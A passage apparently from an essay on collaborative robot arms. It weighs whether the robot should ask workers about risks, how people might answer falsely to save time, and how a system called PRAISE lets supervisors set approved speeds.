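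He suggests that an employer could track how often users confirm a command unchanged after the robot asks about it, since a rising rate may mean that the robot asks too many questions. But it may equally mean that people have stopped reading them. An employer could find out which by occasionally inserting a question to which "yes" is plainly the wrong answer, with the arm switched off.

The colleague who comes past at ten has a different complaint, because nobody consulted him and he never saw the flowchart. Even if the worker were free to accept more risk to her own hand, she couldn't accept risk on his behalf. A scanner protects him without needing input from either of them.

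Supporters of asking the user have a good reply to much of this. She should supply facts while others set the numbers. For example, she says the brackets have a narrow edge, and the software looks up the speed the integrator approved for such parts, so she doesn't need to know what a newton is. PRAISE already allows something like this, because a colleague or an administrator can define a mixing action, including its speed, for others to select. But whoever selects the action can still change its details, so PRAISE doesn't enforce the division.

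The reply works less well when a false answer saves time. At the speeds calculated earlier, calling the brackets blunt would save 20 minutes over 500 one-metre handovers, and a worker behind on her target would soon discover this. An answer that slows the arm down should therefore take effect at once, but one that speeds it up should wait until a supervisor has looked at the part or a sensor has confirmed what she said. If she doesn't answer, the software should assume the edge is sharp.
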